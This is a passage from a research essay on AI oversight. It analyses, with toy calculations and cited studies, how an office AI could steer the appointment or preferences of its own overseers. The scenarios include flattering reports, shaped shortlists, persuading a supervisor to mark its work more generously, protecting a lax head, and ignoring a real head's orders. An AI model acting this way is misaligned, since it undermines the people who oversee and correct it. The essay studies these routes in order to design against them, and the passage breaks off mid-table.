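p · ln(p / 0.5) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / 0.5).

This is about 0.37 for favouring Ana and 0.19 for working on Ben's project. Estimating p by experiment takes many contests. Even 100 trials leave a standard error of up to 0.05 in Ana's chance. An office may appoint a new head only every few years, so in practice the trials would have to use a mock board or a simulation.

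Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, compare distributions for another reason. Their test environment is a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours, and small disturbances can spread unpredictably, so comparison with a single baseline state would reveal little. They sample 1,000 states from a run with the agent and 1,000 from a run without it, then compare how often each kind of cell appears in each place. Where the environment has random elements, even two runs without an agent differ by roughly 10% of the average number of random cells, so an agent that did nothing could appear to have had an impact.

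Comparing probabilities can also miss influence. If an AI always got the board to appoint the wrong expert, as in the earlier example with audits and software, a penalty based on each candidate's overall chance of being appointed would be zero, while a penalty based on individual cases would be as large as possible. The designers could detect this influence by comparing the chances separately for audit years and software years.

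### What a penalty costs in the office

The simplest measurable penalty is the distance between Ana's chance and 0.5, multiplied by a weight λ. Designers can add it to the ordinary or the path-specific objective.

| Action | Distance from 0.5 | Ordinary objective | Path-specific objective | Ordinary, λ = 4 | Path-specific, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help both equally | 0 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
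| Favour Ana's project | 0.4 | 14.4 − 0.4λ | 12 − 0.4λ | 12.8 | 10.4 |
| Work on Ben's project | 0.3 | 12.2 − 0.3λ | 14 − 0.3λ | 11.0 | 12.8 |

With the ordinary objective, equal help scores highest once λ exceeds 3.5, because the penalty for favouring Ana is then larger than her 1.4-point advantage. With the path-specific objective, the competing option is Ben's project, and equal help scores highest once λ exceeds about 3.33. Either way, the office gives up one unit of task value to keep the contest even, because the AI does work worth 6 when it could have done work worth 7.

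The two thresholds are close only by coincidence. Under the ordinary objective, the penalty has to outweigh the AI's stake in the result, so if the gap between Ana's and Ben's rewards were 20 instead of 6, λ would need to be above 17.5. The path-specific threshold would still be 3.33, because that objective removes the AI's stake and leaves only the difference in task value. A designer who doesn't know how much the AI would gain from a particular head can therefore choose λ more safely under the path-specific objective.

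A good weight for the penalty may be hard to find in a realistic setting. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes agents that do nothing unless the weight is small, and with a small weight they may start causing harm again. The problem is worse for agents that are good at prediction, because they can foresee that almost any action changes something, even the weather. Making them worse at prediction would not help, because they need that ability to avoid real harm. A capable office AI might likewise foresee that every email it drafts will slightly affect somebody's career.

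### Penalising shifts in users' preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) ran the most detailed test of a penalty on changes to human preferences, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They wanted designers to be able to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before deploying it, and to train it to avoid unwanted changes.

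Preferences are hidden, so the method infers them from records of what users saw and chose. A neural network estimates a user's next preferences from his history. An assumed rule turns these into a prediction of his next choice, and the network learns by comparing the prediction with what he chose. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it interact with the trained model, adding each simulated choice to the history. Other networks infer a user's initial preferences from his later choices and estimate how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

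The penalty needs a baseline, which Carroll and colleagues call "safe shifts". They used two baselines, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed after seeing random recommendations. The distance from a baseline is the engagement that the chosen items get under the user's actual preferences, minus the engagement the same items would get under the baseline preferences. A recommender therefore receives a large penalty if it makes people like content that they would not have liked under the baseline preferences.

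The experiments used simulated users because users' true preferences can be known only in a simulation. These users tended to adopt preferences they expected to be easy to satisfy. With some preferences, their choices were more predictable, so a recommender could benefit from shifting users toward those preferences. The training data came from 10,000 ten-step histories, with a quarter held back for validation. The researchers compared short-sighted recommenders with ones that planned ahead. The table shows total engagement, averaged over 1,000 histories, for recommenders trained with direct access to the simulated users.

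| Recommender | By actual preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement by moving users to a region where their former selves would have found its content worthless. The penalty stopped this and raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is less than the short-sighted recommender got without a penalty. The paper calls this loss slight, but a company that earns money from engagement might disagree.

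The rise in the sum is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised recommenders were trained on that sum. With equal weights, subtracting the two distances from actual engagement gives one third of the sum of the three columns. A distance can also be negative. Items from the penalised recommender that planned ahead scored 6.21 by users' initial preferences and 5.28 by their actual ones, so its penalty for leaving the initial preferences became a bonus. Carroll and his co-authors warn against optimising this measure blindly, since the resulting system would try to keep people's preferences static.

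The method also resembles a path-specific objective, because it scores items by preferences that the recommender did not shape. Carey and colleagues list it under both headings in their tutorial.

In practice, designers would have to train and assess recommenders on the learned model of users. Carroll's team tried this with recommenders that planned ahead. The penalised one still did far better when tested on the true simulated users, scoring a sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. Scores from the learned model put the two in the right order, but the unpenalised one's was 7.17, more than twice its true score. A designer who relied on the model would have picked the right system but badly underestimated the harm from the wrong one. The model was also learned from thousands of histories, far more than any office has of its own appointments.

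### Unwanted intentions and unwanted drift

Carey recommends path-specific objectives when designers worry that an agent will manipulate a variable on purpose. With such an objective, a recommender's users may still discover new interests and change their preferences, which designers may welcome as long as the recommender did not manipulate them. He recommends impact penalties when designers know how the variable should behave and want to prevent any drift, whatever its cause. In his example, politically motivated content creators are turning a service's users into extremists. An impact penalty gives the recommender a reason to suppress the content, while a path-specific objective gives it no reason to intervene.

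An appointment seldom meets Carey's condition for using a penalty, because designers don't know who ought to become head, or with what probability. The figure of 0.5 is Ana's chance of winning when the AI helps both projects equally, and nobody has decided that she should win half the time. A penalty is easier to justify if the designers mainly want to stop the AI's ordinary work from affecting who wins. A path-specific objective doesn't prevent that.

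### A reason to keep incumbents in post

A penalty limits an agent's influence by making the agent care about the variable, so an AI that had no stake in the appointment now has one. Carey points out that the penalty creates an instrumental control incentive, since the agent gains by keeping the variable near its baseline. In the twin diagram, the path runs from X through A to the penalty.

Suppose the present head has not yet decided to leave, but the board is unhappy with him. The AI is scored on task value, minus a penalty of 4 if the head changes. If it does only its ordinary work, worth 6, the board will replace him with probability 0.8. If it spends some of its time making his record look better, its work is worth only 5, but the probability falls to 0.3. The expected scores are 6 − 3.2 = 2.8 for ordinary work and 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 for protecting the head. The AI therefore protects him,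 as it would with any penalty above 2. Without the penalty, it would have no reason to. If the board wants a new head because this one supervises the AI badly, the penalty gives the AI a reason to keep a bad supervisor.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) calls this kind of behaviour "interference" and gives a test for the incentive behind it. The test removes the task reward, leaves only the penalty, and checks whether any policy does better than the default. Here ordinary work scores −3.2 and protecting the head scores −1.2, so the incentive is present.

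Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate interference in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square and can do so just as quickly without touching the dish. If the penalty measures distance from the starting state, the agent knocks the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, because the penalty treats the meal as an irreversible change.

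A penalty on distance from 0.5 can have a similar effect even when no incumbent is involved. Suppose Ana is the stronger candidate and would win with probability 0.8 if the AI helped both candidates equally. Working on Ben's project would lower that probability to 0.5, but the project is now worth only 5. Under the path-specific objective, only task value and the penalty matter. With a penalty weight of 4, equal help scores 6 − 1.2 = 4.8 and Ben's project scores 5. The AI therefore chooses the less valuable work because it reduces the stronger candidate's chance of winning.

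A baseline of the world without the agent prevents the interference with the sushi, but can lead to what Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In another of their simulations, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Similarly, an office AI told to rescue Ana's failing project might rescue it, then neglect her next one until her chance of promotion was back where it would have been without the AI. Krakovna's team avoid both faults in their simulations with a baseline that resets at each step, but a baseline of inaction is harder to define in an office where withholding help also affects careers.

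## Adding the choice of overseers to the causal diagram

Until now, a single arrow, X → A, has represented every effect of the AI's work on the appointment. That is enough to calculate a score, but it doesn't distinguish between promoting Ana because her project went well and promoting her because the AI wrote her a flattering report, a difference that matters to the board. The earlier methods that Farquhar and colleagues list as covered by their framework mainly protect reward functions and users' preferences. None protects the choice of overseers, and no published work seems to have applied path-specific objectives to it. The diagram below is therefore a new and untested extension.

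### What the appointment variable should record

In the office example, A has two values, Ana and Ben. Real oversight bodies can change in ways that a list of names would miss. Suppose a committee of five approves the AI's deployments by majority vote, and three of its members are strict. If two lenient members join, nobody loses a seat, but the lenient side now has four of the seven votes. Or the committee might keep all its members but lose its power to order retraining. An AI whose score protected only the present members' seats could gain from either change.

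The variable therefore needs to record who holds each seat, how many seats there are, how the members vote and what they may order. It needn't always include the board that makes the appointment. If the board affects the AI's score only through its choice of head, cutting every arrow into A also protects the board. If the board also sets the AI's budget, it needs separate protection.

Describing the overseers in more detail makes the default harder to estimate. With two candidates for one post, the designers need a single probability. With five seats and three candidates for each, there are 243 possible line-ups, even if the committee's size and powers are fixed. Recording only the number of strict members reduces this to six values, but the AI could then gain by replacing one strict member with another who is easier to please. Farquhar and colleagues list choosing variables among the practical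 difficulties of their method, since it is often unclear how to divide up a real setting.

The variable for the choice of overseers could record either people or an office. Potham and Harms write of "designated human principals", which suggests people. In the passage of its constitution that *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic defers to official processes, which suggests an office. An office may be the right thing for an AI to obey, but the variable should record people. A variable defined as "the head of the office" would have the same value whether Ana or Ben wins, so it would never show any influence.

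### Five routes to a post

```
      ┌──► real performance ───────┐
      ├──► apparent performance ───┤
X ────┼──► advice to the board ────┼───► A ───► R
      ├──► shortlist ──────────────┤
      └──► budgets ────────────────┘
```

The AI affects real performance when it fixes a fault in Ana's project and the project succeeds. It affects apparent performance when it writes her progress reports more fluently than Ben's, or finishes her work the week before the board meets and his the week after. The routes also affect each other. For example, a larger budget can improve real performance, which usually affects apparent performance.

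Advice can strongly influence decisions. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people chose between candidates with the help of a racially biased AI. They picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, whereas people without the AI chose equally across groups. *BiasLab*'s own tests found that language models uniformly favoured using AI in hiring. A board that asks the office AI whether AI should help rank the candidates is therefore likely to be told that it should.

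A shortlist can influence the choice before anyone compares the candidates. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a recruitment service, Jobindex, whose recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, an algorithm has offered them a list of recommended candidates, which they may ignore, before they start their own search. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) uses the term "selection power" for the ability to shape which options exist, which of them a decision-maker sees and how they are framed. The paper warns that a system can pass every check on the options it presents and still steer the outcome by leaving others out. For example, if the office AI never puts Ben on the list, an auditor who examines each name on it will find nothing wrong.

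An AI's influence over who oversees it is least visible when it works through budgets. An AI that prepares spending forecasts might make Ana's project look like the better investment, or make the whole office look too expensive, which might lead to the post being cut.

### Which routes are acceptable?

Researchers who study fairness in algorithms have similarly asked which causal paths from a protected attribute, such as gender, to a decision, such as university admission, are acceptable. In Carey's account, fairness depends on what a decision responds to, and safety often depends on what a decision influences. Appointing an overseer raises both issues, because the AI's decision influences the appointment and the board's decision responds to the AI.

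The strictest standard comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have had the same probabilities had the person's protected attribute been different, given everything known about them. With the AI's action in place of the attribute, and e for everything the board knows, the condition is

P(A(x) = Ana | e) = P(A(x′) = Ana | e).

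Ignoring the attribute does not guarantee this. In one of their examples, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. If people of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively, they pay more even though the insurer never looks at race. Likewise, a board that never asks about the AI still responds to it by looking at project results. Kusner and colleagues show that a decision is sure to be fair if it uses only information that the attribute does not affect. For the board, that would mean using only records from before the AI arrived, which seems a poor way to choose a head.

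Other definitions of fairness permit influence along some causal paths. In the standard example, graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley rejected women at a higher rate than men because women applied more often to departments with low admission rates. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) treats the effect through choice of department as fair, and requires only that the decision would have been the same had the person's gender been different *along the unfair paths*. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes that if every path counts as unfair, this becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness.

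Designers still have to decide how to treat causal paths they haven't listed. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) describes two approaches. Under the sceptical approach, every path from the protected attribute to the decision is objectionable unless it passes through an approved "resolving variable", such as choice of department. Under the benevolent approach, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a listed "proxy", such as a person's name. When the decision is who oversees an AI, the sceptical approach is safer because a capable AI may find a path the designers never considered.

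Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that, in general, no test based only on the statistical pattern of decisions can show whether a forbidden route was in use, because two different causal diagrams can produce identical records. An auditor with complete files on past appointments might be unable to tell whether the board had responded to good work or to good reports. Kilbertus and colleagues' test for a proxy P, which an experiment can check, is whether the decision has the same probabilities under do(P = p) for every value p. The office could give several mock boards the same project results, some in polished reports and some in plain ones, and see whether they choose differently.

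### Whose performance is it?

When appointing overseers, the board can reasonably permit effects through an overseer's real performance and forbid effects through appearances, but the same rule fails for the AI's score.

Suppose three quarters of every shift in Ana's chance comes from how the projects actually perform, and the rest from how they look. If the AI favours Ana's project, the rule counts the rise from 0.5 to 0.8 but not the last 0.1. The score is then 5 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 13.8. Equal help still scores 13, and working on Ben's project scores 12.65. The AI therefore favours Ana's project, as it does whenever actual performance accounts for more than about 48% of the shift.

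The comparison with fairness fails here because an AI chooses its actions and has reason to use any route that its score leaves open, whereas no applicant to Berkeley chose her gender to exploit the route through departments. The designers should therefore cut all five routes in the AI's score and let the board decide which ones to respond to. The AI would still have a reason to do good work, because task value counts directly towards its score.

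Even for the board, "real performance" is ambiguous when the AI did much of the work. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes improvement from gaming. When people change their behaviour because they know how they will be assessed, the change is improvement if it raises the quality the assessor cares about, and gaming if it raises only the assessment. In the paper's example, a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule encourages improvement. But if good engineers merely tend to contribute more, extra contributions made to impress the company are not evidence of skill.

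By this definition, the AI's help to Ana is improvement if the board cares about the project and gaming if it cares about how well she would run the office. The project succeeded, but Ana may be no better a manager than before. Suppose a good manager's project succeeds 60% of the time without the AI and a weak manager's 30% of the time. A board that starts with even odds should then believe, after a success, that the manager is good with probability 2/3. If the AI's help raises the two success rates to 95% and 90%, a success should raise that probability only from 50% to about 51%. A board that doesn't know about the help will still raise it to 2/3, which is far too high.

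Miller and colleagues prove that designing an assessment that encourages improvement is as hard as finding out which features cause the quality being assessed and which merely accompany it. So the board has to find out what the AI contributed, and picking a better measure of performance won't solve the problem.

Chiappa and Gillam's method suggests a way to use that information. When an unfair route has affected a measurement, they estimate the unfair part and correct for it rather than discarding the measurement, which keeps whatever else it reveals about the person. Suppose each hour of the AI's help adds one point to a project's result, and an equal split would have given each person 20 hours.

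| Candidate | Hours of AI help | Project result | Result corrected to 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 80 | 70 |
| Ben | 10 | 65 | 75 |

The board would choose Ana on the raw results and Ben on the corrected ones. The correction requires a log of the AI's work and a good estimate of how much an hour of its help improves results, an amount that may differ between projects. It could also be unfair to someone who got more out of each hour by directing the AI well, since that skill is part of the job. But it reduces the AI's actual influence on the appointment, whereas a path-specific objective removes only the AI's motive to influence it.

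### Persuading an overseer instead of replacing one

The reward R depends on both who the head is and what that person wants. If only one of these is protected, the AI can still influence R through the other.

Suppose the AI has a fourth option of spending part of its time persuading Ben to mark its work more generously. The task value is 5.5, Ana's chance stays at 0.5, and Ben's later reward rises from 4 to 9 if he wins. The table shows each action's score when the designers protect neither variable, one of them or both.

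| Action | Neither | Appointment only | Preferences only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help both equally | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Favour Ana's project | 14.4 | 12 | **14.4** | 12 |
| Work on Ben's project | 12.2 | 14 | 12.2 | **14** |
| Persuade Ben | **15** | **15** | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The AI does the most useful work only when the designers protect both variables. If they protect only one, it can still gain from influencing the other, so it either persuades Ben or tries to get Ana appointed in his place.

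The AI's choice of route depends partly on how much work each route leaves it able to do. With the appointment protected, persuading Ben is the best option only if the AI can still do work worth more than 4.5 at the same time. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues more generally that a system able to influence people with little effort will often have an incentive to do so. It also distinguishes removing this incentive, for example by limiting what the system can affect, from hiding it, by having the system optimise as if its influence did not exist. Path-specific objectives hide the incentive, so the AI still has the opportunity to persuade Ben, and any variable the designers forgot to protect is still worth influencing.

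Protecting only the standards of whoever is head would not be enough, even though both routes pass through them. The AI could still gain from Ana's appointment if she would bring in more funding, just as it could with frozen standards.

### Advice that favours the boss

All these calculations assume that the AI influences appointments to gain later reward, but *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) found that language models can favour the interests of a supervisor who offers them nothing.

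Eight models from eight developers were asked to advise a fictional company on its spending. Two sentences in the instructions specified whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board of directors or an outside auditor, and the request was for a recommendation to that recipient. The model also saw a document showing that the chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials the company was on course to beat the target by $40,000, and in the other half to miss it by $30,000. Cutting a research programme or postponing a marketing campaign would make up the shortfall. A third decision, about buying equipment, had no effect on operating income and served as a placebo. All the models were instructed to be objective and to consider long-term value.

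Across 5,757 trials, So and Imas measured how much of the proposed spending each model recommended cutting. The table shows how much larger the cuts were when the company was about to miss the target.

| The model reports to | Increase in the recommended cut, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | 8.1 |
| Board | 3.5 |
| Auditor | 4.3 |

Some increase may be reasonable for any adviser, so the effect of the reporting relationship is the difference between the rows. Compared with the auditor, the difference is 3.8 points, or roughly $2,900 of a $75,000 budget. The evidence for this difference is modest (p = 0.065 on a one-sided test), and somewhat stronger when the board and auditor are pooled (4.2 points, p = 0.027). The equipment decision did not show this effect.

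A follow-up with four models is more convincing. The model always reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to him or to another executive. Recommended cuts rose by 12.2 points when the chief executive stood to gain and by 4.2 points when the other executive did. The averages also hide large differences between models. Five of the eight models responded clearly to the chief executive's bonus, with shifts of 9.5 to 18.8 points, while o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. All eight are well behind the best models of late 2026.

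Asking the models to identify conflicts of interest before advising had an uncertain effect. Telling them that the bonus was a conflict and must not influence their advice reduced the response from 9.7 points to 1.9.

So and Imas study bonuses rather than promotions, and leave hiring to future work, but their study bears on appointments in two ways. First, advice that raises this year's income at the expense of later years could also make a chief executive look better to the board that decides whether to keep him. Second, each trial was a separate call with no memory and no later evaluation, so the models had no future reward to gain from the chief executive. In the diagram, this means there was no path from A to R for a designer to cut. The habit may come from earlier training, although the study doesn't test this. If so, a path-specific objective would help only if further training with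 it changed the habit.

The same design would work for careers. An experimenter could tell the office AI that it reports to Ana, to Ben or to the board, and ask it each time to assess the same two project files. If Ana's marks rise when the AI reports to her, the board should not rely on its advice. A question unrelated to the contest could serve as the placebo.

### Are appointments stable?

The experiments on biased advice suggest that appointments are manipulable as well as subtle, which makes them a delicate state. A path-specific objective makes them safe only if they are also stable, meaning that the AI is unlikely to do harm by influencing them without a motive.

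Farquhar and colleagues suggest that stability may be a fair assumption for systems that can be isolated, such as the code that computes a reward, or that already withstand competing pressures. Appointments can't be isolated from the work on which boards base them. They do withstand competing pressures from candidates, who have always lobbied and flattered, but rival candidates push in opposite directions and each has a reason to expose the other's exaggerations. An AI that works for both candidates has no rival in the office to expose its exaggerations.

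There is some evidence that an AI can cause harm without a motive. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several language models write new versions of 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI was common. The models then compared CVs as an employer's screening tool would. Most preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs.

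That experiment didn't reward models for getting their users hired. If the same happened in the selection of overseers, the people who relied most on an AI would be more likely to supervise it. They might also be less inclined to question its work, though that is a guess. The experiment used models from the GPT-4o generation, and simple remedies, such as telling them to ignore where a CV came from, reduced their preference for their own versions over human ones by 17% to 63%.

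Ordinary helpfulness could do harm in another way. An AI scored on task value goes where its help is worth most, which is often a project in trouble, and projects in trouble may more often have weak managers. Suppose the weaker of two candidates runs the more urgent project in 70% of contests. With equal help, each candidate would have an even chance. If the AI works on the urgent project, its manager wins 80% of the time, as Ben does. The weaker candidate then wins with probability

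0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

The AI has no interest in who wins, but it raises the weaker candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 62%. If urgency were unrelated to the managers' ability, that chance would stay at 50%, although the AI would still change the result of many individual contests.

So stability depends on whether the things that attract the AI's help are related to how good an overseer someone would be. An organisation could check this from its own records by comparing the AI's hours on each project with independent ratings of the managers. It can also make its appointments more stable by correcting project results for the AI's help. In this example, a full correction by the board would bring the weaker candidate's chance back down to 50%.

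## Obeying the overseer who is actually in post

In the calculations so far, the new head has mattered mainly as a source of reward. But the head also gives the office AI orders, which is the main difference between protecting an appointment and protecting a user's preferences. An office AI that goes by what a hypothetical head would have wanted may disobey the real one, whereas a recommender that goes by what Bob used to like may annoy him but isn't disobeying him, since he never gave it an order.

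### An order the AI can read and ignore

Suppose Ana would order audits if appointed and Ben would order reports. The AI gets a reward of 10 for carrying out Ana's order, 4 for carrying out Ben's, and nothing for any other work. Ben's project has also become more urgent, so working on it is now worth 9. The designers score everything the AI does, before and after the board's decision, as if the head were whoever the board would have appointed had the AI helped both candidates equally.

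The AI works on Ben's project, Ben wins, and he orders reports. As before, there is a 37.5% chance that Ana would have won under equal help. Audits therefore score 0.375 × 10 = 3.75 and reports score 0.625 × 4 = 2.5, so the AI carries out audits. If Ana had won despite the AI's work for Ben, she would certainly have won under equal help too, so the AI would carry out audits whichever of them the board appointed.

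Carey says an agent has a *response incentive* on a variable if the variable influences its decision under every optimal policy. A controllable AI should have a response incentive on its overseer's orders. The office AI lacks one because its score doesn't depend on Ben's order. It can read the order but has no reason to follow it.

*Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* describes a similar failure in an AI that orders food for a meetup. In each training episode, the trainers pick a food at random, people say they want it, and the AI earns a reward if they get it. The AI learns to listen because people's words are its only evidence of which food was picked. Once it is in use, though, people object just after it suggests something, and it can work out that its suggestions prompt the objections. The objections are then no longer evidence about the food, so the AI has no reason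 to heed them. The post suggests that the method can still work for a stop button, because the AI shuts down before it learns much about how people react to it. The method gets rapidly worse when people steer an AI continually, as a head of office does.

The AI's help weakens its reason to obey Ben's order in the same way. If the AI had helped both candidates equally, Ben's win would have shown for certain that he was the right judge. Because the AI worked on his project, his win raises the probability that he is the right judge only from 50% to 62.5%. If the AI's help had guaranteed his win, the probability would have stayed at 50%. The more an AI has done to get a head appointed, the less reason it has to obey that head. But the board appointed Ben lawfully and the AI has no authority to overrule it, so this effect is not a useful safeguard.

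### Which arrows to cut and which to keep

The designers can avoid this by cutting the path for one decision at a time. Let X₁ be the AI's choice of project, A the appointment, I the head's order, X₂ the AI's later work and U its score.

```
┌────────── task value ──────────┐
│                                ▼
X₁ ──╳──► A ───► I ───► X₂ ────► U
                 │               ▲
                 └───────────────┘
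```

The cut applies only when the AI scores X₁. By the time the AI chooses X₂, the board has decided, so it scores X₂ using the real head and the real order. Two arrows from the order have to stay: I → X₂, which lets the AI read the order, and I → U, which gives it a reason to comply. The designers should still cut any effect of X₂ on the *next* appointment.

| How the designers score the AI | Project it works on | Later work if Ana wins | Later work if Ben wins |
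|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary total | Ana's | Audits, as ordered | Reports, as ordered |
| Hypothetical head for every decision | Ben's | Audits, as ordered | Audits, against orders |
| Path cut for one decision at a time | Ben's | Audits, as ordered | Reports, as ordered |

So an AI can obey the real head without having a motive to choose that head, at least in this model. (If Ben's project were still worth only 7, the AI in the second row would help both equally, because the board's choice would then reveal exactly who the hypothetical head was.)

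Causal indifference, the stop-order method mentioned earlier, works in the same way. *Human Control* gives its formula, in which the agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[Rᴺ | do(H = 1)] + E[Rˢ | do(H = 0)].

H = 0 means the human requests shutdown, and H = 1 means she does not. Rᴺ is the agent's normal reward, and Rˢ penalises the agent for staying on, so it still has a reason to obey a real request.

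An older method, utility indifference, makes the agent plan as if no stop order will come. Such an agent may build other programs that ignore stop orders, because it expects to lose nothing if they do. Likewise, an office AI scored as if the departing head were staying has no reason to ensure that the tools it builds will obey Ana or Ben.

### When the principal changes

Potham and Harms take the principal as given, but Max Harms has also considered how it might change. In *5. Open Corrigibility Questions*, Harms (2024) asks whether a team can be a principal, and why today's command should take priority over yesterday's. Elsewhere in the same series, he uses stories about Cora, a fictional corrigible agent, and her principal, Prince, to express his intuitions about how such an agent should behave. He has since discarded the formula he proposed alongside these stories, after finding that it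 would reward an AI for ruining the world.

In one story, Prince dies. If he has named a successor, Cora becomes corrigible to that person. Otherwise she finishes her current orders, leaves a note and shuts down. The appointment variable therefore needs a value for an empty post and an incoming arrow from whoever has the right to fill it. Prince has that right in Cora's household, but in the office it belongs to the board, so a departing head has no authority to tell the AI to start taking orders from Ana.

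Harms also asks whether an agent should give any weight to a command it merely expects. For appointments, giving it none seems safer. Otherwise, an AI that was 90% sure Ana would win might start doing what she would want while Ben was still a candidate, which could help her win. Past commands are easier to handle in an office than in a household, because the old head's orders can stand until the new head changes them.

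In another story, Prince tells Cora to treat his friend Harry as part of her principal. She warns him that this seems a very bad idea by her own values, because she will be less able to empower Prince, but she obeys once he confirms. The appointment variable now contains two people, each with a separate arrow for orders, and Cora needs a rule for when they disagree. When Harry wants her to mass-produce a new drug and Prince forbids it, she refuses because refusing has less impact.

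Cora's warning is an open attempt to influence who her principal is. If the causal path through the appointment were cut, an AI would gain nothing from a warning whose only benefit was to change Prince's mind about Harry. Designers who want such warnings would have to reward candour directly.

Later, while Prince is asleep, Harry tells Cora to stop counting Prince as part of her principal. She refuses unless Prince understands and agrees. In the diagram, neither man's order alone can change the appointment variable. This rule prevents a coup, but in an institution it would let every overseer veto his own dismissal. A board must be able to remove a head who objects, so the condition for changing the variable should come from the institution's written rules, which may require only a majority vote.

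In the last of these stories, Harry orders Cora to shut down so that he can alter her mind himself. She shouts to wake Prince, asks Harry whether he is sure, and obeys when he insists. Either member can therefore stop her, even though changing the membership requires both. The arrow from each member's stop order to shutdown has to stay, even when the shutdown may lead to a change of overseers.

An impact penalty on the appointment would work badly here. Suppose Harry's takeover succeeds with probability 0.9 if Cora shuts down and 0.2 if she stays on, and the penalty for a change of overseers is 4. Shutting down then carries an expected penalty of 3.6, and staying on carries 0.8, so she refuses the order unless obeying it is worth more than 2.8. A path-specific objective gives her no such reason to refuse, but no reason to shout either. A simple remedy is a separate system that alerts every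 overseer when one of them orders a shutdown. Harms accepts that Harry could use a physical off switch to disable Cora without waking Prince, and that corrigibility is not a general solution to conflict within a principal.

### When an overseer orders the influence

An overseer may ask the AI to influence an appointment. The board might ask for a comparison of the candidates, or the departing head might tell the AI to get Ana the job. Harms thinks a corrigible agent should ultimately obey even commands that predictably disempower its principal. If the principal is one person, that person's order is enough. With several overseers, the authority has to come from whoever has the right to make the appointment, so the board can ask for the comparison but the departing head cannot order a campaign for Ana. The board could also let the AI choose, but the board would lose its protection against a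 faulty AI.

A path-specific objective already treats the comparison and the campaign differently. Suppose the AI earns 3 for an accurate comparison, whoever is appointed, and the departing head offers it 5 if Ana gets the post. The objective counts the 3 in full. The 5 depends on the appointment, which the designers have fixed at even odds, so it adds 2.5 to every option and gives the AI no reason to campaign.

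The departing head can get round this by calling Ana's project the office's top priority and telling the AI to spend all its time on it. Setting priorities is his job, so the AI should normally comply, and Ana's chance then rises to 0.9 whatever his real reason was. The designers can't remove this route without also removing his power to direct the AI's work. But the board could require its approval for any order that shifts the AI's time between candidates in the months before an appointment, and have the AI report such orders to the board.

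### A guarantee that depends on the overseer

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt prove that even if an AI obeys every order to shut down, two further conditions must hold for its overseer to be safe, whoever that is. H is again the human's request, S = 0 means that the AI and any agents it has created have shut down, and U is the outcome's value to the human, with 0 as neutral.

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The AI always shuts down when the human requests it.
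- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information she has, letting the AI continue has a lower expected value than shutting it down.
- **Caution:** E[U with S set to 0] ≥ 0. Shutting the AI down does no harm on average.

Caution is necessary because an AI could otherwise make itself indispensable, and even a vigilant human would then leave it running. When all three conditions hold, the expected value of U is at least 0. The human requests shutdown whenever it would be better, and the AI obeys. In every other situation, the outcome is at least as good on average as shutdown. The expected value of U is therefore no lower than if the AI were always shut down, and that value is at least 0 by the caution condition.

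Obedience carries over to a new head because do(H = 0) specifies the request but not who makes it. Carey and Everitt also prove that if an obedient policy ensures vigilance, it still does at least as well as shutdown after the human's values and behaviour change, provided she remains vigilant wherever she was vigilant before. Their result is about one person, but replacing that person changes the same two parts of the model, values and behaviour. The guarantee can therefore still hold after a change of head if the new head is vigilant wherever the previous one was.

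An AI that influences who is appointed head can change whether it would be switched off if it were faulty. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the office AI has a serious fault, which would show up in a log. Its later operation is worth 2 if it has no fault, −10 if it has one and keeps running, and 0 if the head switches it off. Ben would read the log and switch off a faulty AI, so the expected value with him as head is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Ana would never read the log and would leave the AI on, so the expected value with her as head is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4.

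| Action before the appointment | Chance of a vigilant head | Expected value of later operation |
|---|---|---|
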